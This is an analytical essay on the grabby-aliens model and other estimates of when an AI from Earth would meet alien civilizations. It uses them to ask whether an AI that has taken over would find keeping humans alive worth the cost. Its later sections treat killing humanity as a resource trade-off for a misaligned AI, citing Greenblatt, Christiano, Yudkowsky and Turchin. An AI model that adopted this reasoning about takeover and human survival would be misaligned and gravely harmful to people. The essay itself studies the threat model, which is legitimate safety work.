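With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times more likely to produce an advanced species. Most advanced species should therefore appear on long-lived planets, far in the future. Hanson and his co-authors calculate in the journal version of their 2021 paper that six hard steps would put humans among the earliest 11% of advanced species even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1%.

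One possible answer is that planets of small stars are not habitable, for instance because flares strip away their air or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if advanced life has to evolve much as it did on Earth. Ocean worlds seem to be common and would have few of these problems.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness" proposes that humans appeared early because species can arise in empty regions only until grabby civilizations fill them. In its model, those civilizations will occupy nearly all of space within a few billion years. Humans are early compared with all the species that could have evolved if space had stayed empty, but not compared with those that can evolve before it fills.

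### Three parameters and three observations

The model has three parameters, each estimated from a different observation: the power n, a constant that sets how common grabby civilizations are, and how fast they expand.

The history of life on Earth gives a rough value for n. If a planet gets through all its hard steps in time, the steps and the time left over at the end each take an equal share of its habitable lifetime on average, even if some steps are much harder than others. Six hard steps therefore make seven parts.

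Earth's habitable lifetime is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain for complex life. Dividing the lifetime by the time remaining gives 4.9 parts, or 3.9 hard steps. Life first appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and dividing the lifetime by that interval gives 13.5 parts, or 12.5 hard steps. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. Two intervals from a single planet can't narrow the range much further, and Kipping (2026) notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that other researchers have challenged the hard-steps idea itself.

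The power n determines only how fast the chance of a new civilization rises. The model uses today's date to estimate how large that chance is. Hanson and colleagues assume that humans have some chance of starting a grabby civilization within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual for such a start. Today's date is then like one draw from the dates on which grabby civilizations begin. Few grabby civilizations would start as late as now if they were much more common, because they would have filled space long ago, and most would start much later if they were much rarer.

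The date when humans appeared is a single draw, which could be early or late by chance, so the model gives humans an equal chance of being anywhere in the order, from the first civilization to the last. The date counts as evidence even if humans never expand. Hanson and colleagues compare this to standing on a strange planet and sensing that you could jump 1.3 meters instead of the usual half meter, which would let you conclude that gravity is weak there even if you never jumped.

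The fact that we see no alien civilizations is evidence of how fast they expand. The computer scientist Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late* that a civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light arrives almost as soon as the first light from it, so anyone who can see it coming has little time left. The table shows this for a civilization that starts one billion light years from Earth, ignoring cosmic expansion. The last column covers all the places and dates from which light could have reached Earth by now. It gives the share from which an expanding front would still be on its way.

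| Expansion speed, as a share of light speed | Front reaches Earth after | Time in which Earth could see it coming | Visible starts whose front has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 billion years | 9 billion years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 2 billion years | 1 billion years | 87.5% |
| 90% | 1.1 billion years | 110 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 1.01 billion years | 10 million years | 3% |

In the model, grabby civilizations already hold a third to a half of all space, on average, when a new one starts. If they expanded slowly, several would probably be in view, and most would look larger than the full moon, but astronomers see none. Their absence from view is much less surprising if they expand fast, because nearly all the civilizations that humans could have seen would already have arrived here, and humans would not have evolved to see them.

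Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky very badly, and conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. Even half the speed of light fits poorly if there are six hard steps. In their simulation of that case, fewer than a quarter of civilizations see an empty sky when they start.

All this assumes that people would notice a region that aliens had taken over. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without leaving much to see. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes were subtle, people could not infer from the empty sky how fast aliens expand. Astronomers might then find faint circular borders on the sky where one region meets another.

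### How the simulation works

Once n is known, a computer can generate the pattern of civilizations:

1. Take a cube of space and a span of time. Treat opposite faces of the cube as joined, so that a front leaving through one side comes back through the other.
2. Draw 100 million possible starts. Each has a random position and a random date, and later dates are more likely, as the power law requires.
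3. Go through the starts from earliest to latest. Delete any that fall inside territory that an earlier surviving civilization has already reached.
4. Let the survivors grow at the same speed in all directions until they touch. Each place belongs to whoever gets there first.
5. Convert the results into years by supposing that one of the survivors starts today. Repeat this for every survivor that starts under an empty sky.

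Suppose a civilization starts 10 billion years after the Big Bang and expands at half the speed of light. Four billion years later, its front is 2 billion light years out, if we again ignore cosmic expansion. The simulation deletes a possible start then if it is 1.5 billion light years from the civilization's origin, but keeps it if it is 3 billion light years away.

The actual simulation accounts for cosmic expansion. It measures distances on a grid that stretches with space, so galaxies keep roughly the same positions on the grid, and it stretches its unit of time to match. A front that passes local galaxies at a constant speed therefore also crosses the grid at a constant speed.

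Hanson and colleagues argue that a frontier would keep its speed relative to the galaxies around it, because each outpost gathers local resources before it launches the next probes. A thrown object would gradually slow down relative to those galaxies. They compare the frontier to an airplane, whose engines set its speed through the surrounding air.

The grabby aliens model simplifies the history of cosmic expansion, mostly leaving out its recent acceleration. Using a curve that fits the last few billion years better has about the same effect as adding hard steps, which makes meetings happen sooner.

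### What comes out

In the model, grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of space. Once they have filled the rest, each will hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The model's website, Grabby Aliens (2021), summarizes this as roughly one civilization per million galaxies and estimates that we could meet one in roughly a billion years.

The paper gives detailed results for two combinations of n and speed. "Middle half" means that a quarter of cases fall below the range and a quarter above it.

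| | 6 hard steps, half light speed | 12 hard steps, three-quarters light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the universe when civilizations start, middle half | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
| Time until a civilization from Earth meets another, middle half | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Time until the meeting, earliest 1% of cases | Under 19 million years | Under 6 million years |

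The headline range of 200 million to 2 billion years runs from about the lowest of these quartiles to about the highest, so it leaves out the earliest and latest quarters of cases. An AI that wanted to be 99% sure of being ready would have to prepare for a much earlier meeting.

Civilizations meet sooner when there are more hard steps, because they start closer together in time. If the chance that a region has produced a civilization rises as time to the power n, where n is the number of hard steps, that chance will double 3.6 billion years from now when n is 3, 1.7 billion when n is 6 and 0.8 billion when n is 12. With a high n, most civilizations start shortly before space fills up, so they have less time to grow before they meet and each ends up with fewer galaxies.

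Faster fronts hardly meet any sooner in this model. Today's date fixes the timing, so a higher speed means that civilizations must be rarer. If every front moves twice as fast and every civilization is twice as far from its neighbors, the same fronts collide on the same dates, and each civilization gets eight times as many galaxies. The earlier meetings in the second column are therefore mainly due to the extra hard steps.

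In the first scenario, more than three-quarters of grabby civilizations start after today, so humans are still somewhat early. That fits with our seeing no other civilizations, because those that start early are less likely to see any. But the paper cautions that the power law is a worse approximation when humans are among the first, so the longest waits and largest territories are the least reliable results.

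Hanson's first post on the model, *How Far To Grabby Aliens?*, gave a median waiting time of about half a billion years. Naudé (2023) repeats this older estimate in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*.

### A worked example

Hanson and colleagues count about 0.07 galaxies per cubic megaparsec, including many much smaller than the Milky Way. A megaparsec is 3.26 million light years. At that density, a million galaxies take up about 14 million cubic megaparsecs, or a cube 243 megaparsecs (about 790 million light years) on a side. If there is one civilization per million galaxies, neighbors start about that far apart.

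If an AI from Earth and its nearest neighbor both set out today at half the speed of light, the gap between them would close at the speed of light, and they would meet halfway after 790 million years. Cosmic expansion would widen the gap slightly and add about 20 million years.

The neighbor probably does not start on the same day. If d is the distance between the two starting points, s is the speed of both fronts and h is the neighbor's head start, they meet after

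d / 2s − h / 2

If the neighbor starts 500 million years before the AI, it has covered 250 million light years by the time the AI starts, and they meet about 540 million years later. If the neighbor starts 500 million years after the AI, they meet just over a billion years after the AI starts. These results all fall within the middle half of cases in the paper's first scenario.

How soon civilizations meet depends on their spacing as well as their timing. If they were scattered at random, the nearest would typically be only about 440 million light years away, and two fronts that set out today would meet after about 450 million years. In the model they are more evenly spaced, because each one prevents others from starting nearby. The estimate also depends on how many galaxies are counted. Kipping uses 0.01 per cubic megaparsec, which leaves out most small galaxies. At that density, one civilization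 per million galaxies would mean a spacing of about 1.5 billion light years and a meeting after about 1.6 billion years.

The AI would have plenty of warning. If both civilizations started expanding today from 790 million light years apart, the AI's leading probes would detect the first light from its neighbor after about 530 million years. The AI would then have about 260 million years to prepare before the two expansion fronts met. An AI that had kept only scans or genomes of people could use that time to re-create them.

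### Quiet civilizations along the way

An AI might meet quiet civilizations, which don't expand in a way visible from afar, long before it met a grabby one. The model doesn't predict how common quiet civilizations are. But Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect one to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if more than ten thousand arise for every grabby one. We should expect one to be active here now only if that ratio is more than ten million to one, assuming each lasts a million years.

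If a thousand quiet civilizations arise for every grabby one, the quiet ones would be about 79 million light years apart, ten times closer together than the grabby ones. An AI expanding at half the speed of light could reach the site of the nearest in about 160 million years. If quiet civilizations usually last only a million years, the AI would probably find ruins. A living one would be confined to a small region, while the AI would already hold many galaxies, so the AI would have little need for its trust.

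### An encounter is a border

Two grabby civilizations meet when their regions, each millions of light years across, grow until they touch. In the worked example, each side has filled a sphere of about half a million galaxies by then. Both have been using advanced technology for hundreds of millions of years, and both are probably run by AIs, if Naudé is right that any advanced aliens people might encounter are likely to be machines.

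Neither side is likely to have much better technology. Aaronson reports Hanson's suggestion that the technology of a civilization intent on spreading would approach the limits set by physics within about ten million years. A head start of 500 million years would give the neighbor about seven times as much space as the AI when they met, but most of it would be too far from the border to help in a fight. Civilizations this evenly matched have the most to gain from trusting each other.

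The model doesn't specify what civilizations do after they meet. Hanson and his co-authors suggest that they might fight over territory or keep a peaceful border. This affects only the final number of galaxies per civilization, which is calculated on the assumption that each civilization keeps the territory it holds.

The border also grows quickly. The two spheres first touch at a single point, but 100 million years later they meet along a disk about 400 million light years across. Probes at one edge of the disk would have to wait 400 million years to hear how probes at the opposite edge had handled the aliens. The AI would have many separate encounters along this border, and its local representatives would have to handle each without asking for instructions.

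A grabby civilization would also have several neighbors. Crystals in cooling metal form in a similar way, growing from separate points until they touch, and a typical crystal ends up with about 14 neighbors. If grabby civilizations have a similar number, an AI that missed its chance to impress the first neighbor could still try with the others.

Earth would be about 400 million light years behind the border. At half the speed of light, the trip would take about 800 million years, so people on Earth could not act as ambassadors unless they set out long before the meeting. The AI would have to send people out with its early probes or re-create them near the border. Scans and genomes would be much easier to carry than living people. A living society could travel too, but it would have to keep up with the expansion for most of a billion years.

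### Something from Earth has to expand

All these meeting times assume that a grabby civilization starts from Earth. According to Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021), our descendants can expect an encounter in roughly a billion years if they avoid extinction. The model's timing does not depend on who expands, so an AI that killed everyone and then spread through space would meet aliens on the same schedule as one that took humans along.

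An AI that stayed in the solar system would wait about twice as long to meet aliens, because only they would be expanding. In the worked example, the aliens would arrive after about 1.7 billion years, and the AI would face them with the resources of a single star. An indifferent AI that wanted as much matter and energy as possible would have strong reason to expand instead.

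## How the estimate changes under other assumptions

The grabby aliens estimate of 200 million to 2 billion years depends on the assumption that humans are a fairly typical starting point for an expanding civilization. This nearly guarantees that other civilizations exist, since a typical civilization is one of many. If Earth's civilization is the only one, an AI could expand forever without meeting anyone. An AI could also face a response on the day it took over, if aliens are already hiding in the solar system.

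### The chance that nobody is there

The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilizations the Milky Way contains. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the fractions of those that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the average time a civilization stays detectable. People usually put in one best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this makes an empty galaxy look far less likely than it is.

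"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance that a given star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, and does this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases, because several factors are sometimes low together and their product is tiny.

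The real uncertainty is much greater, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and his co-authors allow the rate at which life begins to vary by tens of orders of magnitude in either direction. Their model gives the Milky Way an average of 27 million detectable civilizations, but the median is only 0.32, because a minority of results with very many civilizations pulls up the average. They then adjust for different kinds of evidence that there are no other civilizations around.

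| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Nobody within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The failure to detect alien signals hardly changes the estimate, because astronomers have searched so little of the sky. The absence of alien settlers in our part of the galaxy changes it a lot, but only if civilizations tend to settle other stars. Civilizations that stayed at home would also leave our part of the galaxy empty, and an expanding AI might still find them.

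### How much of the universe is within reach

A spacecraft travelling at the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years of Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that this region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. About three of them become unreachable every year, roughly one part in five billion.

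Probes traveling at half the speed of light can reach only half as far, and so only an eighth as many galaxies. But if aliens also set out today at that speed, the two sides can meet in the middle from starting points up to 16.5 billion light years apart, so all 20 billion galaxies count toward the estimate.

At one grabby civilization per million galaxies, there would be about 20,000 in that sphere. If there were only one per 20 billion galaxies, the AI would have about a 63% chance of having at least one neighbor it could meet. The nearest would typically be about 12 billion light years away, and they would not meet for more than 20 billion years.

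After about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to travel from the Local Group (the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies) to any other group. An AI that had not met aliens from outside the Local Group by then never would. Ord cautions that these limits assume the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it stopped accelerating, distant civilizations might have much longer to find each other.

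Counting only reachable galaxies makes little difference to the Drake estimate. The observable universe has more than 20 times as many galaxies as the reachable universe, but the rate at which life begins is uncertain by so many orders of magnitude that a factor of 20 changes the chance of being alone by only about one percentage point.

### What our own existence is evidence for

Humans exist and see no aliens, but people disagree about what to conclude from this. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) describes the two most popular rules for drawing a conclusion. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favors theories that make it more likely that somebody like us would exist, and therefore favors universes with many civilizations. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) treats us as a random draw from a group of similar observers, so it favors theories that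 make us typical of that group, however large the group is.

Suppose a crowded theory predicts a thousand civilizations like ours, a sparse theory predicts ten, and the two seem equally plausible at the start. Under SIA, the crowded theory becomes 100 times as likely as the sparse one, or about 99% likely. Under SSA, the fraction of civilizations that appear as early as ours matters, not the total. If that fraction is half in the crowded theory and a twentieth in the sparse one, SSA favors the crowded theory by ten to one.

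The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, by Tristan Cook, applies both rules to an extended version of that model. It uses three sets of starting assumptions about how easily intelligent life evolves. The table shows the resulting chance that humans are alone in the observable universe.

| Rule | Life evolves easily | Middle case | Life rarely evolves |
|---|---|---|---|
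| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| SSA, comparing us with civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, comparing us with all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The choice of rule therefore matters much more than the starting assumptions. Cook's result under SSA also differs from that of Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly used SSA and concluded that grabby civilizations exist. The difference comes from the other explanation for why humans appeared so early, which is that planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. Cook starts out doubtful about those planets, so his calculation mostly favors that explanation, which doesn't require aliens. He finds that anyone certain that such planets are suitable should expect grabby civilizations within reach even under SSA. Astronomers may eventually help settle this by studying the planets of red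 dwarfs.

Cook prefers to ask how much to bet on each possibility. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare, and whose choices match those of identical copies elsewhere, should bet as if the chance of being alone were 0.2%. In the worlds that matter most to such a person, a region the size of the reachable universe contains about 40 grabby civilizations, or roughly one every 8 billion light years. An AI that wanted to maximize paperclips and reasoned the same way would bet similarly. Cook adds that a high enough chance of war with neighboring civilizations reverses the result, because there is then more to gain in worlds without neighbors.

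He also describes the world, out of a million drawn at random, that best fits human observations. It has about 7,000 grabby civilizations per observable universe, spaced roughly 4 billion light years apart and expanding at 80% of the speed of light. They already hold 22% of space, and their light will probably reach Earth in about 1.5 billion years. An AI expanding at the same speed would meet one sooner, after about a billion years, because it would be traveling towards it.

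### If there were no hard steps

Brandon Carter proposed hard steps because humans appeared late in Earth's habitable lifetime. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet, and he could think of nothing that would have delayed our ancestors. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a lack of oxygen delayed them.

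People can't live permanently in air with less than about half of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs nearly 90% of today's level. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. Humans would then have appeared late because Earth took so long to become suitable, even if intelligence was likely to evolve after that.

Supporters of hard steps point out that some crucial transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. Mills and his co-authors reply that earlier attempts may have died out without a trace, or that the first success may have left no room for another. Photosynthesis in plants and algae began when a cell took in a bacterium over a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago, although many biologists had thought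 that this had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants, and if those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

The evidence does not settle whether Earth's history included hard steps. The five most popular candidates are spaced fairly evenly through that history, as Carter's theory predicts, and he raised his own count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). If the rise of oxygen was a lucky accident, it would itself be a hard step, in geology instead of biology. Mills and colleagues accept this and do not claim to have disproved hard steps. They propose checking the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets, because plentiful oxygen there would suggest that Earth's history was not unusual.

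If the evolution of intelligent life required no hard steps, civilizations like ours are more common, and the nearest one should be closer. But the case for grabby aliens would also be weaker, because it relies on humans having appeared surprisingly early, and without hard steps our arrival is much less surprising. There could be many civilizations, none of which expand.

Kipping's simpler model leaves out hard steps. It assumes that each galaxy has the same small chance per year of producing something that spreads, such as self-copying probes. Its only inputs are that chance, the speed of spread and the earliest possible start. If probes travel at 10% of the speed of light and could have started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would fill half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. At nearly the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would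 be enough.

This sets a maximum for how common expansion can be, but no minimum. SSA gives little reason to favor one rate over another below that maximum, or even above it, because observers can appear only in space that hasn't been filled. Under SIA, the best-supported universe is about 63% full, because it has enough civilizations to make us likely and still has room for us. Kipping's formula then implies that an AI leaving Earth at the same speed as the other civilizations would have an even chance of meeting one within roughly 0.6 to 1 billion years. Dropping hard steps therefore barely changes the date of an encounter, provided that any civilization expands.

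### Aliens that may already be close

All the dates so far assume that the sky is as empty as it looks. The survey of 100,000 galaxies would have missed a civilization that used only a few percent of its galaxy's starlight. Machines that expand as quietly as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes could already have passed Earth unnoticed. Human existence would still be evidence against expanding aliens who stop new life from arising, but not against aliens who leave it alone.

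John Ball's 1973 zoo hypothesis is that aliens know about Earth and deliberately avoid it. The usual objection is that every civilization would have to comply. A message takes up to 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so civilizations would struggle to agree on a policy or enforce it for billions of years, and a single group that broke it could reveal the others. Kipping reports similar doubts about any explanation in which all civilizations behave alike.

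A single civilization that got here first could avoid that problem. It might have spread quietly across many galaxies and let life develop on the planets it passed, intervening only when someone threatened to become a rival. This hypothesis is hard to test because it fits everything astronomers have seen and would fit almost anything else they might see. An AI would be testing it by launching its first interstellar probes, since the older civilization might see them as a sign of a rival and intervene.

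Other quiet civilizations might be small rather than hidden. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that aliens have not filled the galaxy because nobody can sustain exponential growth for long. If so, an AI that could sustain such growth and travel at half the speed of light would reach any of these civilizations in the Milky Way within 200,000 years.

Relatives of life on Earth could also be nearby. In panspermia, living things travel between planets, for example inside rocks thrown into space by impacts. If life took billions of years to get through its earliest stages somewhere else and then reached several planets at about the same time, they would all have had the same head start, so civilizations could be clustered even if they are rare in the universe. *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox* describes a bolder version from Francis Crick, who helped discover the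 structure of DNA. He suggested that aliens may have seeded Earth on purpose, in which case they might want to know the result.

No one has found life beyond Earth, let alone life related to ours. Microbes on Mars with the same genetic code would show that life can travel between neighboring planets, but not that it can travel between stars. We also see no sign of other civilizations, which limits how advanced any relatives could be. A civilization a million years ahead of us, traveling at 10% of the speed of light, would already have had time to cross the galaxy. Any relatives in the Milky Way are therefore probably behind us, quiet, or very new to space travel. An AI from Earth might find them while they were still microbes or animals.

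### What a watcher would change

A watcher in the solar system could affect the AI's choices far more than a civilization at a distant border, partly because it could act at once. If the AI cares half as much about an outcome for every ten million years it has to wait, it would care roughly 10³⁰ times less about a border a billion years away than about a watcher that could punish or reward it this year.

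A watcher would also see the takeover directly and could be much stronger than the AI. The oldest known rocky planets formed about 11 billion years ago. Kipping calculates that if evolution there took as long as it did on Earth, a civilization could have appeared 6.5 billion years ago. A young AI with the resources of one planet would have good reason to care what such a civilization wanted.

An alien watcher might not want humans protected. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and no aliens intervened. A watcher that let this happen may not care about human deaths, or may have a firm rule against interfering, and either would leave the AI free to kill everyone. A watcher that cared only about rivals would stop the AI's probes however well the AI had treated people. Humans would be safer with a watcher that tolerates disasters within a species but objects when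 a machine destroys a planet's life. Even then, the AI might satisfy the watcher by sparing the forests and oceans while killing the humans.

### The scenarios side by side

The table lists the earliest encounters first. Each probability holds only if the reasoning behind its row is correct. The delays are for an AI that expands about as fast as the aliens do, or at half the speed of light if the aliens don't expand.

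| Scenario | Chance of any encounter | Typical distance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden watcher | Unknown | In or near the solar system | None |
| Another civilization in the Milky Way, by the Drake estimate | 0.4–47% | Under 100,000 light years | Under 200,000 years |
| Grabby aliens model | Nearly certain | 790 million light years | 200 million to 2 billion years |
| No hard steps, space 63% full | Nearly certain | 1.3 billion light years for slow probes, 13 billion for the fastest | 0.6 to 1 billion years |
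| Cook's model under SIA | Over 99.9% | 4 billion light years | About 1 billion years |
| Cook's model under SSA | 5–36% | Varies widely | Varies widely |
| Anyone in the observable universe, by the Drake estimate | 15–61% | From nearby stars to the edge of reach | From years to tens of billions of years |
| One civilization per 20 billion galaxies | 63% | 12 billion light years | Over 20 billion years |
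| Nobody else | 0% | None | Never |

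## Whether keeping humans alive is worth its cost to the AI

An AI might not meet aliens for a billion years, but it would have to start protecting people in its first months of power. Protecting them is worthwhile to the AI when p × d × (H − S) > C. Here p is the chance of an encounter, d is the weight the AI gives to results that far in the future, H − S is how much more valuable living humans would be in an encounter than the best substitute that takes few resources, and C is what the AI gives up by keeping humans alive.

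Splitting H − S into two factors makes it easier to estimate. Let v be the share of the AI's goals that depends on how the encounter goes, and let m be the fraction of v that living humans would add, compared with the substitute. If p counts only encounters with aliens who care in some way about humans, keeping people alive pays when

p × m × v × d > C

### What the AI would give up

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects that keeping people physically alive would delay the AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause only while it moved people in, and then continue. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay it for longer, though probably still by less than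 a year, and he estimates the loss at around a billionth of those resources.

Ord's figures for the reachable universe support this. About three of its 20 billion galaxies drift out of reach each year. A month's delay would therefore lose the AI a quarter of a galaxy, or a little over 10⁻¹¹ of the total, and losing a billionth would take nearly seven years.

Delay matters more if aliens are close, because they take the space the AI reaches too late. Suppose neighbors start 790 million light years apart and expand at half the speed of light, as in the worked example for the grabby aliens model. An AI that leaves a year late meets each neighbor about a quarter of a light year closer to home and loses roughly two billionths of its territory. If it leaves a month late, it loses less than a fifth of a billionth.

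Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a similar range in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessing that killing everyone would gain the AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He too expects a delay of about a month, and he thinks the delay matters far more than the energy in living things. Soares, who wrote the post, recalls that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, a finished Dyson swarm would take less than a thousandth of a second to collect as much energy as the whole biosphere contains.

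Turchin estimates how much matter an AI would need to keep humanity alive on a space station. He allows ten tons per person, or about 100 billion tons in total. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and he estimates that it makes up half of the easily reachable solid material in the inner solar system, so the station would take about 10⁻¹¹ of that material. His figure excludes time, energy and computing, and he accepts that a very young AI might value human bodies more highly, as a convenient source of carbon.

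Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, estimates how much sunlight an AI would lose by sparing Earth. Leaving a gap in its swarm of solar collectors to keep Earth lit would lose it 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output for as long as the gap stayed open. Keeping people alive without preserving the planet would take much less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, not counting energy lost in producing food.

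| Estimate | What the AI gives up | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, people in shelters | Under a month of expansion | Well under 10⁻⁹ | Everything it could ever reach |
| Greenblatt, scans only | A shorter delay | About 10⁻¹² | Everything it could ever reach |
| Christiano | Mostly delay | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ | Everything it could ever reach |
| Turchin | Material for a space station | 10⁻¹¹ | Accessible solids in the inner solar system |
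| Yudkowsky | Sunlight for the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output |

The last two figures are shares of a single solar system, so they become negligible once the AI controls other stars. Greenblatt notes that giving humans a whole star in the long run would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's resources. Delay is harder to make up for, because the AI can never reach the galaxies that move out of range in the meantime. Delay is therefore the best basis for estimating C, and one billionth is a cautious estimate that is probably too high.

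All these estimates assume that the AI has no rivals on Earth. If two AIs were competing and industry doubled every month, the one that paused for a month to build shelters would end up half the size of the other. Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because even a couple of days' delay could decide who gets most of the resources. No plausible benefit from a distant encounter with aliens would make up for losing those resources.

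### What an encounter could be worth

In his online debate with a critic, Turchin estimated a 10% chance that the AI would meet aliens and, if it did, a 10% chance that having preserved humans would make a difference. On those figures, killing everyone would add one percentage point to the risk that the AI fails to survive. Turchin's total is two points because he adds an equal risk from simulations. If everything the AI wants depends on its survival, v is 1 and the benefit of keeping humans alive is 10⁻², which is ten million times a cost of 10⁻⁹. Keeping them alive would therefore still be worth the cost if they were a million times less useful than Turchin supposes.

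These probabilities are guesses, and the stakes are probably overstated. A civilization that holds a million galaxies is unlikely to be destroyed by a bad encounter at one border, since most of its territory would be too far away to be in danger. Turchin's 10% also covers any benefit that preserving humans might bring, including benefits that a stored copy could provide just as well.

In a more modest case, the AI might have a one in ten chance of meeting aliens who care about humans. A good agreement with them would be worth 1% of everything the AI could achieve, because it would not have to arm the whole border. Having living humans instead of scans would raise the chance of that agreement by 0.01 percentage points. The benefit before discounting would then be 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0001, or 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times the cost.

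The low cost of keeping humans alive does not help them if m is zero. Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that reaches the Earth to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he wouldn't spend it on something he doesn't want. He also wouldn't pay $77 for a cookie that was worth that much to him, because he could buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, an AI would not keep people alive for a benefit that it could get from a file.

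### How patient the AI would have to be

Suppose the benefit is 10⁻⁷, the cost is 10⁻⁹ and the encounter is a billion years away. Keeping humans alive pays only if the AI values a result at that date at more than a hundredth of the same result today. If it discounts the future at a constant rate r, d is e^(−rt) after t years, so r must be less than

ln(100) / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ a year

The AI must therefore discount by less than about five parts in a billion each year. The table shows how this limit changes with the wait and the size of the benefit. The last column uses the 1% benefit from Turchin's figures and his cost of 10⁻¹¹.

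| Wait | Highest discount rate if the benefit is 100 times the cost | Highest rate if it is a billion times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million years | 23 parts in a billion a year | 104 |
| 1 billion years | 4.6 | 21 |
| 2 billion years | 2.3 | 10 |
| 20 billion years | 0.23 | 1 |

The benefit would have to be ten million times larger relative to the cost for keeping humans alive to remain worthwhile to an AI four and a half times as impatient. If the AI were twice as impatient, halving the wait for the encounter would be enough. The argument therefore depends much more on when the encounter happens and how the AI values the future than on exactly how useful humans would be.

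An AI that discounted future benefits by 1% a year, as a person might, would keep humans for an encounter with aliens only if it expected the encounter within about 460 years. Even on Turchin's numbers, the limit would be about 2,100 years. Such an AI could still keep humans because of aliens hidden in the solar system, but not because of aliens in other galaxies.

An AI also loses more by keeping humans alive if it is impatient. For an AI that discounts at 1% a year, getting everything a month late is as bad as losing 0.08% of it, or about 800,000 billionths. Greenblatt thinks that a slight wish to keep people alive would stop being enough if a month's delay mattered to the AI much more than losing a millionth of its resources. A month's delay is as bad as losing a millionth for an AI that discounts at about 12 parts in a million a year. The AI's discount rate would have to be about 2,600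 times lower than that for it to care about the billion-year encounter in the example.

Some AIs would be this patient. One that wants as many paperclips as possible, and doesn't mind when they exist, would not discount the future at all. But it would still have to allow for the chance that it won't survive with its goals intact. If it faced a five in a billion risk each year of being destroyed or having its goals drift, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged, and the argument would fail just as it would for an impatient AI.

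### A billionth of the universe is still whole galaxies

A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies, with perhaps two trillion stars. One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that such a sacrifice shouldn't be called small just because the AI owns so much else. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, unless they like variety, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that liked humans slightly, but preferred what it could build with 20 galaxies, would always build that instead.

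Another commenter estimated how much computing an AI could do with the material that supports one person. The commenter assumed that this material weighs a hundred times as much as the person, and that the AI could turn it into computers near a plausible physical limit. Those computers could perform about 10³⁹ operations a second. Today's computers would need about three billion years to do one second's worth of that work.

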